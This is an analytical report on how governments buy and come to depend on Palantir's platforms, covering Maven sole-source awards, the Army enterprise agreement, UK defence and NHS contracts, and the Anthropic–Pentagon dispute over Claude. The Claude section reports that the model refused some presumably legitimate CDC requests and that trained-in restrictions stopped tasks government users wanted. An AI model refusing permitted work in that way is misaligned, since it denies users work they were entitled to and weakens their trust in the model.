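Some evidence suggests that testing can lead officials to end a bad system. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud. They did so after bias audits, citing results that showed it performed worse than the existing process. The city had tested it in a pilot and brought in outside evaluators, so officials had figures to support their change of mind.

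An auditor also needs access to the software. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, calls for clear red lines and for open systems that independent experts can check. A contract that protected the supplier's trade secrets from the auditor would prevent such checks. The auditor should not copy the platform's data, however, because a second copy of everyone's records would create another risk. The auditor would mostly need the permissions, the logs and a list of connections. Even then, it could miss files that leave the platform, such as the Medicaid data that ICE passed to Palantir over a chat program.

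### Whether extra approval takes too long

Officials can fairly object that this oversight takes time they may not have. A committee that met once a month would be too slow to help people without water after a hurricane or an ally that needs warning of an incoming attack.

Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that efficient police software can remove bureaucratic friction that serves as an important check in a state under the rule of law. This is true of some friction, such as having to persuade another office to release a file, but retyping shipment figures into a spreadsheet protects nobody. A useful way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the step gives someone a chance to refuse. If it doesn't, the agency may as well automate it.

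For real emergencies, a law could let an agency start a new use immediately if it told the auditor within a day and the permission ended after, say, 30 days. Most of the relief work after Hurricane Helene could have gone ahead under such a rule. If the military wanted a permanent role for Maven in disasters, it would have to apply after the emergency had passed.

Agencies may call too many things emergencies or keep the data after the emergency ends. Lawmakers could reduce the second risk by banning the use of relief records for arrests or penalties. Officials could agree on that rule before the next storm, and it would not delay deliveries.

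## How contracts grow: sole-source awards and enterprise agreements

An agency usually has to buy licences or support before it can put a platform to a new use. If it holds a competition, it must first publish its requirements, which gives rival suppliers, journalists and legislators a chance to question them. Much of Palantir's government work is awarded without this step. US federal agencies have committed $3.2 billion to the company since 2024, roughly half of it through contracts with no other bidder, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* (2026).

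### Buying Maven from one supplier

A sole-source award is a government contract given without competition, with a written reason why only one supplier will do. Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023) gives the Pentagon's reason for buying five months of Maven licences and support this way. Officials called the Maven licence "the only product that meets all Government requirements" and wrote that developing a replacement would take "several years". The purchase cost $12.98 million, according to the award notice that SAM Daily (2023) reproduced.

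Part of this reasoning is convincing. Officials had spent about two years looking at other systems and found that these lacked dozens or even hundreds of the necessary data connections, which nobody could have built in five months.

But Palantir was the only possible supplier largely because of an earlier contract. In September 2020 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $91.2 million to adapt its commercial platform into what became Maven. The government kept the rights to its data and some rights to the government models and code that Palantir modified, but it owns no rights to the code Palantir developed, so a rival would have had to start again. Officials then compared the alternatives with everything the finished product could do and found that none matched it.

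They also argued that because Palantir holds more than 800 patents on the platform, only its staff know enough to support it. That does not follow, because although a patent can stop a competitor from copying an invention, it is a public document that explains how the invention works.

The 2020 contract went through a loose form of competition. It came from a Broad Agency Announcement, an open call for research proposals in which companies need not be bidding for the same job. The notice and HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, list the later awards.

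| Date | What the Pentagon bought | Value | Competed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Research and development that produced Maven | Up to $91.2 million | Yes |
| April 2023 | Five months of licences and support | $13 million | No |
| May 2024 | A five-year follow-on contract | Up to $480 million | No |
| May 2025 | A higher ceiling on the same contract | Up to $1.275 billion | No |

The last two figures are ceilings, and by September 2025 officials had used only 23% of the higher one. Still, a company that won a research contract in 2020 could earn fourteen times as much from the follow-on contract without competing for it.

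The main obstacle in 2023 was time, and more than three years have passed. Army Contracting Command promised to keep surveying the market before any future purchase and was looking for other suppliers through a separate research call. That could work if somebody paid to develop a rival system until it could compete. Otherwise, officials can truthfully write at every renewal that a replacement would take years. It would take longer each time, because the replacement would also have to perform the tasks added to Maven since the last renewal. Function creep therefore strengthens the legal case for not holding a competition.

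The public had little chance to comment. The Pentagon released the notice, heavily redacted, about two weeks after it made the award. According to *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023), the notice also revealed the name "Maven Smart System".

### The Army's enterprise agreement

An enterprise agreement is a single contract under which many offices can order a company's products on terms agreed in advance. The U.S. Army (2025) signed one with Palantir on 31 July 2025, with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. It merged 75 contracts. Palantir was the prime contractor on 15 of these and a subcontractor on the other 60. Other defence agencies can also use the agreement. The Army did not open it to competition and received one bid, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039*.

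The Army has to buy only a guaranteed minimum, which it has not disclosed, rather than the full $10 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). Danielle Moyer, who runs the contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, said that if a better deal or another competitor came along, the Army could leave "without any repercussions". She may well be right about the contract, but the Army would still have to replace any software that its soldiers had come to depend on.

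By the end of 2025, the Army and other agencies had committed $414 million in 20 orders, one of them for $252.5 million, according to Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*. The true total may be higher, because Federal Compass counts $21.2 million for Vantage, the Army's data analytics platform, while HigherGov lists $68.9 million for the same order. At $414 million in five months, commitments would reach the contract's ceiling in about ten years. That pace may not last, because some of the total is old work moving to the new contract.

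The Army expects to save money through volume discounts and by no longer paying reseller fees. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026), an article by the Army's own contracting staff, gives a forecast of up to $5.3 billion in savings over the whole life of 14 enterprise contracts combined, which replaced 118 separate ones. A discount on Palantir's usual price doesn't show what a competitor would have charged.

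Before signing, the U.S. Army promised in a published notice that the agreement "will NOT substitute competition on ANY future programs" and that officials would reassess it every 18 to 24 months. The first reassessment is therefore due in 2027. Lynch writes that orders for anything outside the original 75 contracts must be competed, although an office can order without competition if someone approves a sole-source justification.

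Some early orders put that promise in doubt. In September 2025, less than two months after the agreement began, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs computer networks for the Pentagon, ordered $2 million of evaluation licences for its financial operations. HigherGov lists the order as sole-source. An office normally buys evaluation licences to try something out, so this was probably a new use, though an older contract may have covered something similar. HigherGov also lists another uncompeted order, for a system that tracks Army units' property. The Army could reply that neither is a "program". The promise is weak because a new use of a general platform rarely needs to be one.

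An office that wanted Palantir's software for a new job used to have to negotiate its own contract. Under the enterprise agreement, it can now order from a price list, and a single order can be worth up to $1 billion. The public may learn very little about these orders. In January 2026, the Army ordered up to $3.2 million of work on Maven under the agreement, and the entire official description in HigherGov is "Maven Smart System (MSS)".

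An August 2026 draft memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg, with the subject line "Funding Palantir", directed officials to buy up to $243.9 million of the company's services by the end of March 2027. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes the memo as an order to find uses for the software. This reverses the usual order of procurement, because officials had to start with a product and look for problems it could solve.

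The memo did not name a contract or a legal ground for avoiding competition. A Pentagon official called it "standard practice" and said that similar memos go out about many other companies. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that Feinberg might only have been asking for ideas. The Pentagon could settle whether the memo was standard practice by publishing a few of the others.

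### The British defence partnership

In 2022, the UK's Ministry of Defence bought three years of Palantir's software for £75.2 million without advertising the contract. A press release at the time said that any part of UK defence would be able to use the software, whether for front-line operations, budget decisions or maintenance planning. Because the scope was so broad, later users had little reason to explain publicly how they were using it.

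On 18 September 2025 the UK government and Palantir announced a strategic partnership. According to the government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in the UK and create up to 350 jobs. The partners also intended to identify defence work worth up to £750 million over five years, including tools for choosing and attacking targets, with purchases to come later.

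The first large one came three months later. The Ministry of Defence's *Transparency Notice* (2025) announced a further three years of licences and support for £240.6 million, starting in April 2026. This was a direct award, the British term for a sole-source contract, and the ministry had not put the 2022 contract out to competition either. It explained that a new supplier would have to rebuild the data architecture and get it through security approval again, and that staff would need retraining. It also said that changing supplier would disrupt military operations and make it harder to work with NATO allies that use Palantir.

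These costs are real, and they also amount to vendor lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when a better option exists. The UK Defence Journal reported that defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament the ministry had relied partly on a legal ground for cases where a change of supplier would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". The more tasks a ministry runs on a platform, the more easily it can meet that test.

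David Allen Green, a former government adviser on procurement law, argues in *Land and Expand* (2026) that the ministry should have anticipated this, because the 2022 contract listed an "Exit Management Plan" among its schedules. The ministry never published the plan, but Green infers that it was not good enough to allow a competition in 2025. That is likely, though the ministry might have preferred to stay even with a workable plan. Green also notes that the contract notice does not explain why the price more than tripled. The new contract may cover more users or more functions, but outsiders can't check, because the ministry missed the legal deadline for publishing it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that publication was more than six months late by 12 November 2026 and that an official blamed an "admin error".

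In September, the government presented the partnership mainly as news about investment and jobs, but a minister later told MPs that the ministry had negotiated it as part of developing the new contract. MPs debated the contract in February 2026, after the ministry had awarded it. Green adds that officials should not award a contract in return for money the supplier promises to spend elsewhere. If the £1.5 billion influenced the award, a smaller British company could hardly have matched it.

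### Lobbying and moves between government and Palantir

The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that Palantir had hired people from the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. In one quarter, the company spent more on lobbying than Northrop Grumman, a long-established defence contractor. Staff had also moved both ways between Palantir and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Palantir's former head of intelligence and investigations became the federal government's chief information officer.

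At least 100 members of the Trump administration also have some investment in the company, according to a ProPublica database that The Next Web cites, and the president has disclosed a holding of at least $1 million. Feinberg's disclosures don't list any investment in it.

This is good evidence of access and possible conflicts of interest, but it does not show that any particular contract would otherwise have gone to another company. Palantir's accounts also suggest that lobbying in Washington is not the main reason for its growth. Its revenue from the US government rose 90% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but its total revenue rose 93%, so sales to other customers grew slightly faster.

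For *Revealed*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) obtained internal records of a council at which Britain's Ministry of Defence meets its major suppliers. Barney Kistruck, the ministry's industrial strategy director, told its first meeting in June 2025 that there would be an "emphasis on procurement reform". He left the ministry that August and joined Palantir nine days later. The timing alone does not show that he did anything for the company while in office. Pollard has said that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir took part in the £240.6 million award, but that assurance would not cover an official whose link to the company began afterwards.

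The same records contain better evidence of influence. In September 2025 the ministry asked Palantir and five other council members how it could buy software faster. Palantir led the review, and Louis Mosley presented the results to Pollard in February 2026. One of its 35 recommendations was to let the ministry expand proven contracts without new competitions. By May, officials reported that they had carried out many of the recommendations and rejected one.

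The direct award came two months before Mosley presented the review, so the review can't explain it. Other suppliers would also benefit from less paperwork. The records don't establish that the recommendations officials carried out included the advice on competition. But they show that a supplier advised its customer, out of public view, on the rules that will govern the supplier's next contract, and that the customer mostly agreed.

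### Why agencies keep buying

Officials have sensible reasons for returning to a supplier they know. They can get bulk discounts and save by reusing tested software. An office that already has agreed terms can also order without months of negotiations, which is important if soldiers need the product during a war.

Some agencies have also tried to build their own software and failed. ICE's Homeland Security Investigations spent more than $150 million on RAVEn, its replacement for Palantir's FALCON. In August 2026 an inspector general found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it, Tang reports, and the agency began to shut it down.

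RAVEn's failure is a strong argument against building such a system in-house, but a weaker one against inviting bids. The visa-vetting competition that ICE cancelled two months later was for outside contractors, and another company, Steampunk, was already running the system. ICE gave Steampunk $1.65 million to keep running it for up to two years during the move to Foundry. Tang considers the consolidation sound engineering after RAVEn, but notes that ICE's five-page justification contains no evaluation of why it chose Palantir. A short competition might still have selected Palantir, and given ICE a price and a reason for the choice.

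### Switzerland's refusal

Switzerland declined to buy from Palantir. An internal Swiss army report raised the fear that the company would pass confidential military data to the CIA and the National Security Agency, according to *Concerns Regarding Palantir Technologies in NHS Data Systems* (2026), a briefing by Medact, a health charity that opposes Palantir's work for the NHS. Palantir says the report is inaccurate, and in 2026 it took the Swiss magazine Republik to court over its coverage. The court case can't establish whether the army's fear was justified, and the report is evidence that officers considered the risk unacceptable, not that any data leaked.

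The Swiss army was also in a much easier position than the British ministry. It had no Palantir architecture to rebuild or staff to retrain, and because Switzerland is not in NATO, it had less need to match the systems of allies that use the software. Its decision suggests that the time to weigh such a risk is before the first contract, when the sums are small and few people are paying attention, though it doesn't show that Britain could have refused as easily in 2025.

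### Whether Microsoft is the bigger dependence

In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, McCluggage (2026), a former director of IT strategy at the UK's Cabinet Office, argues that the attention on Palantir is misplaced and that the government depends far more on Microsoft, whose software is on every civil servant's desktop. The spending figures make this plausible. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, counted at least £992 million that the government has spent with Palantir or agreed to spend. Although that total covers several years, it is less than 4% of the roughly £26 billion that McCluggage estimates the public sector spends on IT.

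A price rise or a failure at Microsoft would therefore probably affect more offices than one at Palantir. But spending is a poor guide to the risk of function creep. A ministry can write all its letters in Word without relying on it to determine which records belong to the same person or which target to strike first. Replacing a word processor would be expensive and annoying, but replacing a common data model would be harder because staff would have to work out again what every shared record means.

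The comparison with Microsoft doesn't excuse how governments buy from Palantir. McCluggage, who makes the comparison, calls Palantir's £240 million defence contract "indefensible". If dependence on a few suppliers is the problem, rules on competition and exit plans should apply to Microsoft as well.

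## Who limits the uses, the supplier or the state

A company that objects to how a government uses its technology can stop supplying it. Google did this when it left Project Maven in 2018, but Palantir replaced it and the work continued, so the departure ended only Google's own involvement. Google has since returned to this kind of work. CSIS lists it among the companies that agreed in 2026 to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

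A supplier that stays can influence a customer by forbidding some uses in its contract and by designing the product so that some uses take much less effort than others. In the invented city, the supplier could have offered a licence that ruled out debt collection. If it had shipped the platform with a ready-made map of debtors, the enforcement office would probably have asked for access sooner. Both sides have to sign a contract, but few customers ever discuss which features a product comes with.

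Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, tried to keep two contractual bans in its work for the Pentagon. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the resulting dispute as an apparent return to the tensions over Project Maven. Unlike Google, which chose to leave that project, Anthropic wanted to keep working with the Pentagon.

### Claude's place in Maven

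Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through AIP, its language-model software. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, and until the dispute Claude powered Maven's language-model functions. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years.

Anthropic limits Claude in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The first two are design choices that can block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some presumably legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease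 Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

Defence and intelligence agencies used a separate version, Claude Gov. Its safeguard could score a request for risk but could not block it, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy for the military was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI picks a target and attacks it without a human deciding to. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

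### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two bans, one concerning autonomous warfare and the other surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

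On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the Pentagon's request into a general rule by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

That same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that they might lose access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said he had wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". The California court appears to describe the same episode in its finding that Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

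A senior official also raised a practical objection in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), arguing that it was often unclear what the two bans covered and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a company over individual uses. As an example, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, this was a poor proposal, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But it was an offer to relax a ban, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

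On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential. Amodei refused two days later. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely.

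### The label and the order to stop

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter containing the formal label. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here."

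Civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. They included the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the housing finance regulator, none of which needed autonomous weapons.

The Justice Department later described the label's effect more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department told the court that military contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers.

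### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It won almost completely in California and lost in Washington, where the main ruling is *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
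|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk from Anthropic | It cannot alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed | It trains restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped tasks that government users wanted |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
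| Result | The label, the president's order and the ban on contractors' dealings were unlawful | The label was lawful, by two votes to one |

The two accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't alter a model once it is installed, but it could train the next one to refuse more requests. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, which should catch most such changes, though testers can't try every request.

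The two accounts of the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile. The California court pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after labelling it, and that the government was discussing work on the company's newer model, Mythos. Officials who feared sabotage would probably have done neither. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in Washington, called the label a "spectacular overreach", according to a report carried by Newsday. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

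Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the California ruling rejects the wider ban on the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal that ruling.

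### Which models replaced Claude

The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military went on using Claude in the war for a time, even though the Pentagon had rejected the model's terms of use. Some forces moved away from Claude sooner than others. In March, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

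On 10 September Michael reported that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The six months had already run out, so the remaining tenth was late. Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

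Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, and neither speed nor popularity measures accuracy. Scientific American points out that every AI model fails in its own ways. Staff who had learned when to distrust Claude would have to learn this again with the models that replaced it.

### One model behind every function

CSIS quotes Michael as saying, after the break with Anthropic, that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning that it had only one AI supplier for this work and could not quickly switch to another. On a shared platform, this dependence affects far more than the disputed uses. The two bans concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Maven also used a language model to answer questions about uploaded documents and to help disclosure officers look up policies, such as which allies could see a satellite image. Staff could build further functions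 with Maven Logic. When the Pentagon removed Claude, all of these functions needed a new model, so officers whose work was unrelated to the dispute also had to change tools.

The same would have happened if Anthropic had withdrawn, gone bankrupt or fallen badly behind its competitors. In September, Michael himself called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute. He wants several suppliers, all on "the same exact terms". Having several protects the Pentagon if it loses one, but with identical terms, a ban like Anthropic's could return only if the Pentagon accepted it for all of them.

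The Pentagon can switch models faster than it can replace the platform that uses them. Palantir says its software works with many companies' models, and the Pentagon moved Maven off Claude within months. In 2023, the Pentagon said replacing Maven itself would take several years.

### Palantir's position on responsibility

Palantir, the supplier that the Pentagon would find hardest to replace, also claims the least say over how customers use its product. It generally holds, as it did on ELITE, that its customers control the data, which leaves them responsible for its use. The company has avoided a public fight like Anthropic's, and its customers do not have to worry that it will object during an operation.

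But this position covers only what a supplier forbids, and Palantir's engineers also help determine what is easy. If Maven's targeting screen showed the age of the intelligence behind each target as prominently as the time to strike, officers might be more cautious. ELITE's neighbourhood search makes it easier to plan a sweep. Customers may have asked for these features and remain responsible for using them, but the design still affects what thousands of officials do day to day.

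In his February statement, Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Palantir's executives are also unelected. If the objection is sound, it should apply to a supplier's default settings and menus as well as to its bans, and the government should want to approve those settings and menus too.

The NYU Stern centre suggests that Palantir write permitted uses into its contracts, which would put the company in roughly Anthropic's position in February. Few suppliers will be keen to try this now. Vincent reported in October that seventeen former US officials from both parties had warned in a legal brief that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

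### Whether elected governments should decide alone

The main reason to leave these decisions to the government is accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Government control is also more practical, because if every supplier had its own bans, a lawful order could be permissible on one unit's software and forbidden on another's.

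The principle seems right, but it doesn't justify much of what the Pentagon did. Anthropic never had a practical veto, because it could not see the military's requests or switch Claude off. The Pentagon had worked under the two bans since at least March 2025, and had given the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the California court noted that nobody disputed its freedom to choose one. The government could therefore have avoided the bans by ending the contract and hiring another company, as it eventually did.

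The Pentagon's better point is that it was about to go to war and could not replace Claude quickly, so Anthropic's refusal affected it more than a supplier's objection normally would. But the Pentagon had created this problem itself by relying on a single model.

It also matters which part of an elected government decides. An appointed secretary set the "any lawful use" rule in a memo, without a vote in Congress.

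### When a supplier's refusal is the only limit

The opposing argument is that a use may be lawful only because legislators never foresaw it. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of millions of phones. Analysts reading them by hand could follow a few dozen people. A language model connected to the records could summarise everyone's movements, and the purchase would still be lawful. Germany's constitutional court treats this kind of analysis as an intrusion in its own right, but the American Privacy Act mostly regulates one system of records at a time. Until the law covers such a use, a supplier's refusal may be all that prevents it.

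An "any lawful use" clause also makes function creep easier. It permits every future use that no law forbids, so an agency never has to renegotiate the contract before using a model for something quite different. Renegotiation would at least require someone to describe the new use.

But the dispute shows how little protection a supplier's ban provides. The Pentagon could have broken either of Anthropic's bans without the company finding out, and the bans stopped applying once other companies took over the work. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, although some of their staff evidently shared them. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March over the same two issues, which she said "deserved more deliberation than they got".

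The bans also did not cover the worst harm so far associated with this kind of targeting, the missile strike on the school in Minab, which happened while the military was still using Claude. Anthropic's ban on weapons that act without a human decision did not cover hasty decisions by people. Whether or not Claude had any part in choosing the target, neither ban would have prevented the strike, because the reported failure was that commanders relied on old intelligence without checking it properly.

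The company's refusal led to a public argument, which Maven's earlier growth mostly had not. Former military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in the Washington case. This is the kind of open dispute that Koops's definition calls for, although it began only because one company was willing to lose a large customer.

Congress could write the two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous killing, into law so that they last. "Any lawful use" would then exclude both, whichever company's model the Pentagon used, and the Pentagon would have no reason to ask a supplier for an exception.

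## Leaving a supplier: Homes for Ukraine and the NHS platform

A government that dislikes its supplier's prices or conduct can threaten to leave, but the threat is credible only if leaving is practical. Two British public bodies have had to decide whether to leave Palantir. Both took its software almost free in an emergency and later began paying for it. In September 2025 the housing ministry moved its Homes for Ukraine scheme to a system its own staff had built. In November 2026 health ministers decided to keep the NHS Federated Data Platform with Palantir until 2029.

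### Homes for Ukraine

The government launched Homes for Ukraine in 2022 so that people fleeing the Russian invasion could live with hosts in the UK. The housing ministry, the Home Office and local councils had to share sensitive records, including safeguarding checks, and they needed a system almost at once. Palantir offered to run one free for six months. UKAuthority, citing a 2023 study by the National Audit Office, reported that the ministry paid £4.5 million for the next 12 months and £5.5 million for the 12 after that.

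The ministry had planned to change supplier before the second paid year because it calculated that this could be better value. Officials reviewed the plan in early 2023 and decided that switching might cost more. A new supplier would have start-up costs, the changeover could go wrong, and the replacement might not be as good. They kept the existing system, although the ministry had introduced it so quickly that nobody did the usual testing, and some councils found it confusing.

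Early in 2023 the government's chief commercial officer also wrote to Palantir to express concern about companies that offer public bodies a service for little or nothing to gain a commercial foothold. The concern was justified, because a free trial avoids the competition that a paid contract would normally need. But refugees were arriving in 2022, and a competition would have taken months. The ministry could have accepted the free offer and set a date for a competition at the same time.

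In summer 2024 the ministry began building its own replacement, called Share Homes for Ukraine data. It had less than a year to write the software and move three years of records, according to MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), a blog post by the team responsible. The team built only the features councils would need on the first day. It reused the government's standard web designs and three years of research into how people used the old system. It moved the data in phases so staff could check it several times, and gave councils training and telephone support.

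The new system went live in September 2025 and the ministry left its contract with Palantir. The team puts the saving at "millions of pounds a year" in running costs. The auditors last reported an annual price of £5.5 million, so the saving is probably between £2 million and £5.5 million, unless the price had since risen. MHCLG Digital doesn't give the cost of building the system, so it is impossible to tell how soon the saving will cover it. Councils in Scotland and Wales, which had their own systems, are preparing to join, and this should increase the saving.

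### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir's work for the NHS also began at almost no cost, when the company agreed in March 2020 to help manage Covid data for £1. At a parliamentary committee hearing in July 2025, the chair asked Mosley whether he understood the concern that his company had bought its way into the NHS.

In December 2020 the government extended the work for two years. The media organisation openDemocracy complained that the government had done so quietly and that the extension covered matters other than Covid, including Brexit, according to ITPro's *Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir*. After campaigners sued over the £23 million deal, the government promised not to extend it beyond Covid without consulting the public, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *We’ve won our lawsuit over UK govt's £23m NHS data deal*. A spokesperson told ITPro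 that the campaigners had dropped a case they couldn't win. If openDemocracy described the extension correctly, the data store was a clear case of function creep, because a system for one disease took on unrelated work and the public debate began only after a lawsuit.

NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, then held an open competition for a permanent platform, something the Ministry of Defence did not do for its Palantir contracts. The competition ran late, so NHS England paid Palantir £11.5 million to carry on in the meantime (HSJ, *NHSE pays £11.5m to extend Palantir data contract*). In November 2023 a group of companies led by Palantir won the new contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years. By then Palantir had worked with the NHS's data for more than three years. That experience must have helped its bid, though the assessors may also have thought it had the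 best product.

### Separate installations and one national copy

Each hospital trust and each integrated care board (the body that plans and pays for care in an area) has its own installation of the platform and decides who may use it. Two trusts therefore share software but cannot read each other's records. NHS England also runs a national installation. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that local bodies remove names and NHS numbers from the data they share nationally.

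At a hearing of the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026, Martin Wrigley said that identifiable data passes through a staging area on its way from local installations to the national one, and that NHS England had stopped requiring engineers, including Palantir's, to get permission for each project there. Officials replied that access was temporary and that a separate NHS England team audited it. They admitted that the published privacy assessment had wrongly mentioned only NHS staff. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on patient confidentiality, had raised concerns. Giving new users access is one form of function creep, and an accurate assessment would have let people object to it.

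### Safeguards against lock-in

NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists several protections against dependence on Palantir. Witnesses at the June hearing doubted some of them, and the way the platform works limits others.

| Safeguard | Its limit |
|---|---|
| The NHS committed to only three years, with options to extend by two, one and one | The NHS must have a replacement ready, or a way to manage without one, when each option comes up |
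| The NHS owns its common data model and the products it builds | Palantir owns Foundry, on which those products run |
| The NHS can export its data at any time, and the contract covers migration | Staff would still have to rebuild the screens and workflows that use the data |
| Hospitals keep their patient records in other systems | This protects the records but not the tools for planning operations and discharges |
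| NHS staff develop and maintain many of the products | Job cuts are reducing the number of digital staff |
| Other suppliers can offer applications through a "Solution Exchange" | Applications made for this platform would also need moving |

The data model is probably the most valuable of these. NHS England has put it on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), a record of ministers' written answers. A new supplier could start from it instead of having to work out again how to describe things like beds and appointments. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised MPs to get a guarantee that the model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property.

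Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault. Each trust has a deposit box and uses the bank's tools to build things inside it. If the trust changes banks, it can take the contents but must leave some of the tools behind. Hennessy also agreed that the trusts most at risk of lock-in are those that had very little before. These trusts also benefit most, since almost any system is better than a spreadsheet.

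### How many hospitals use it, and whether it helps

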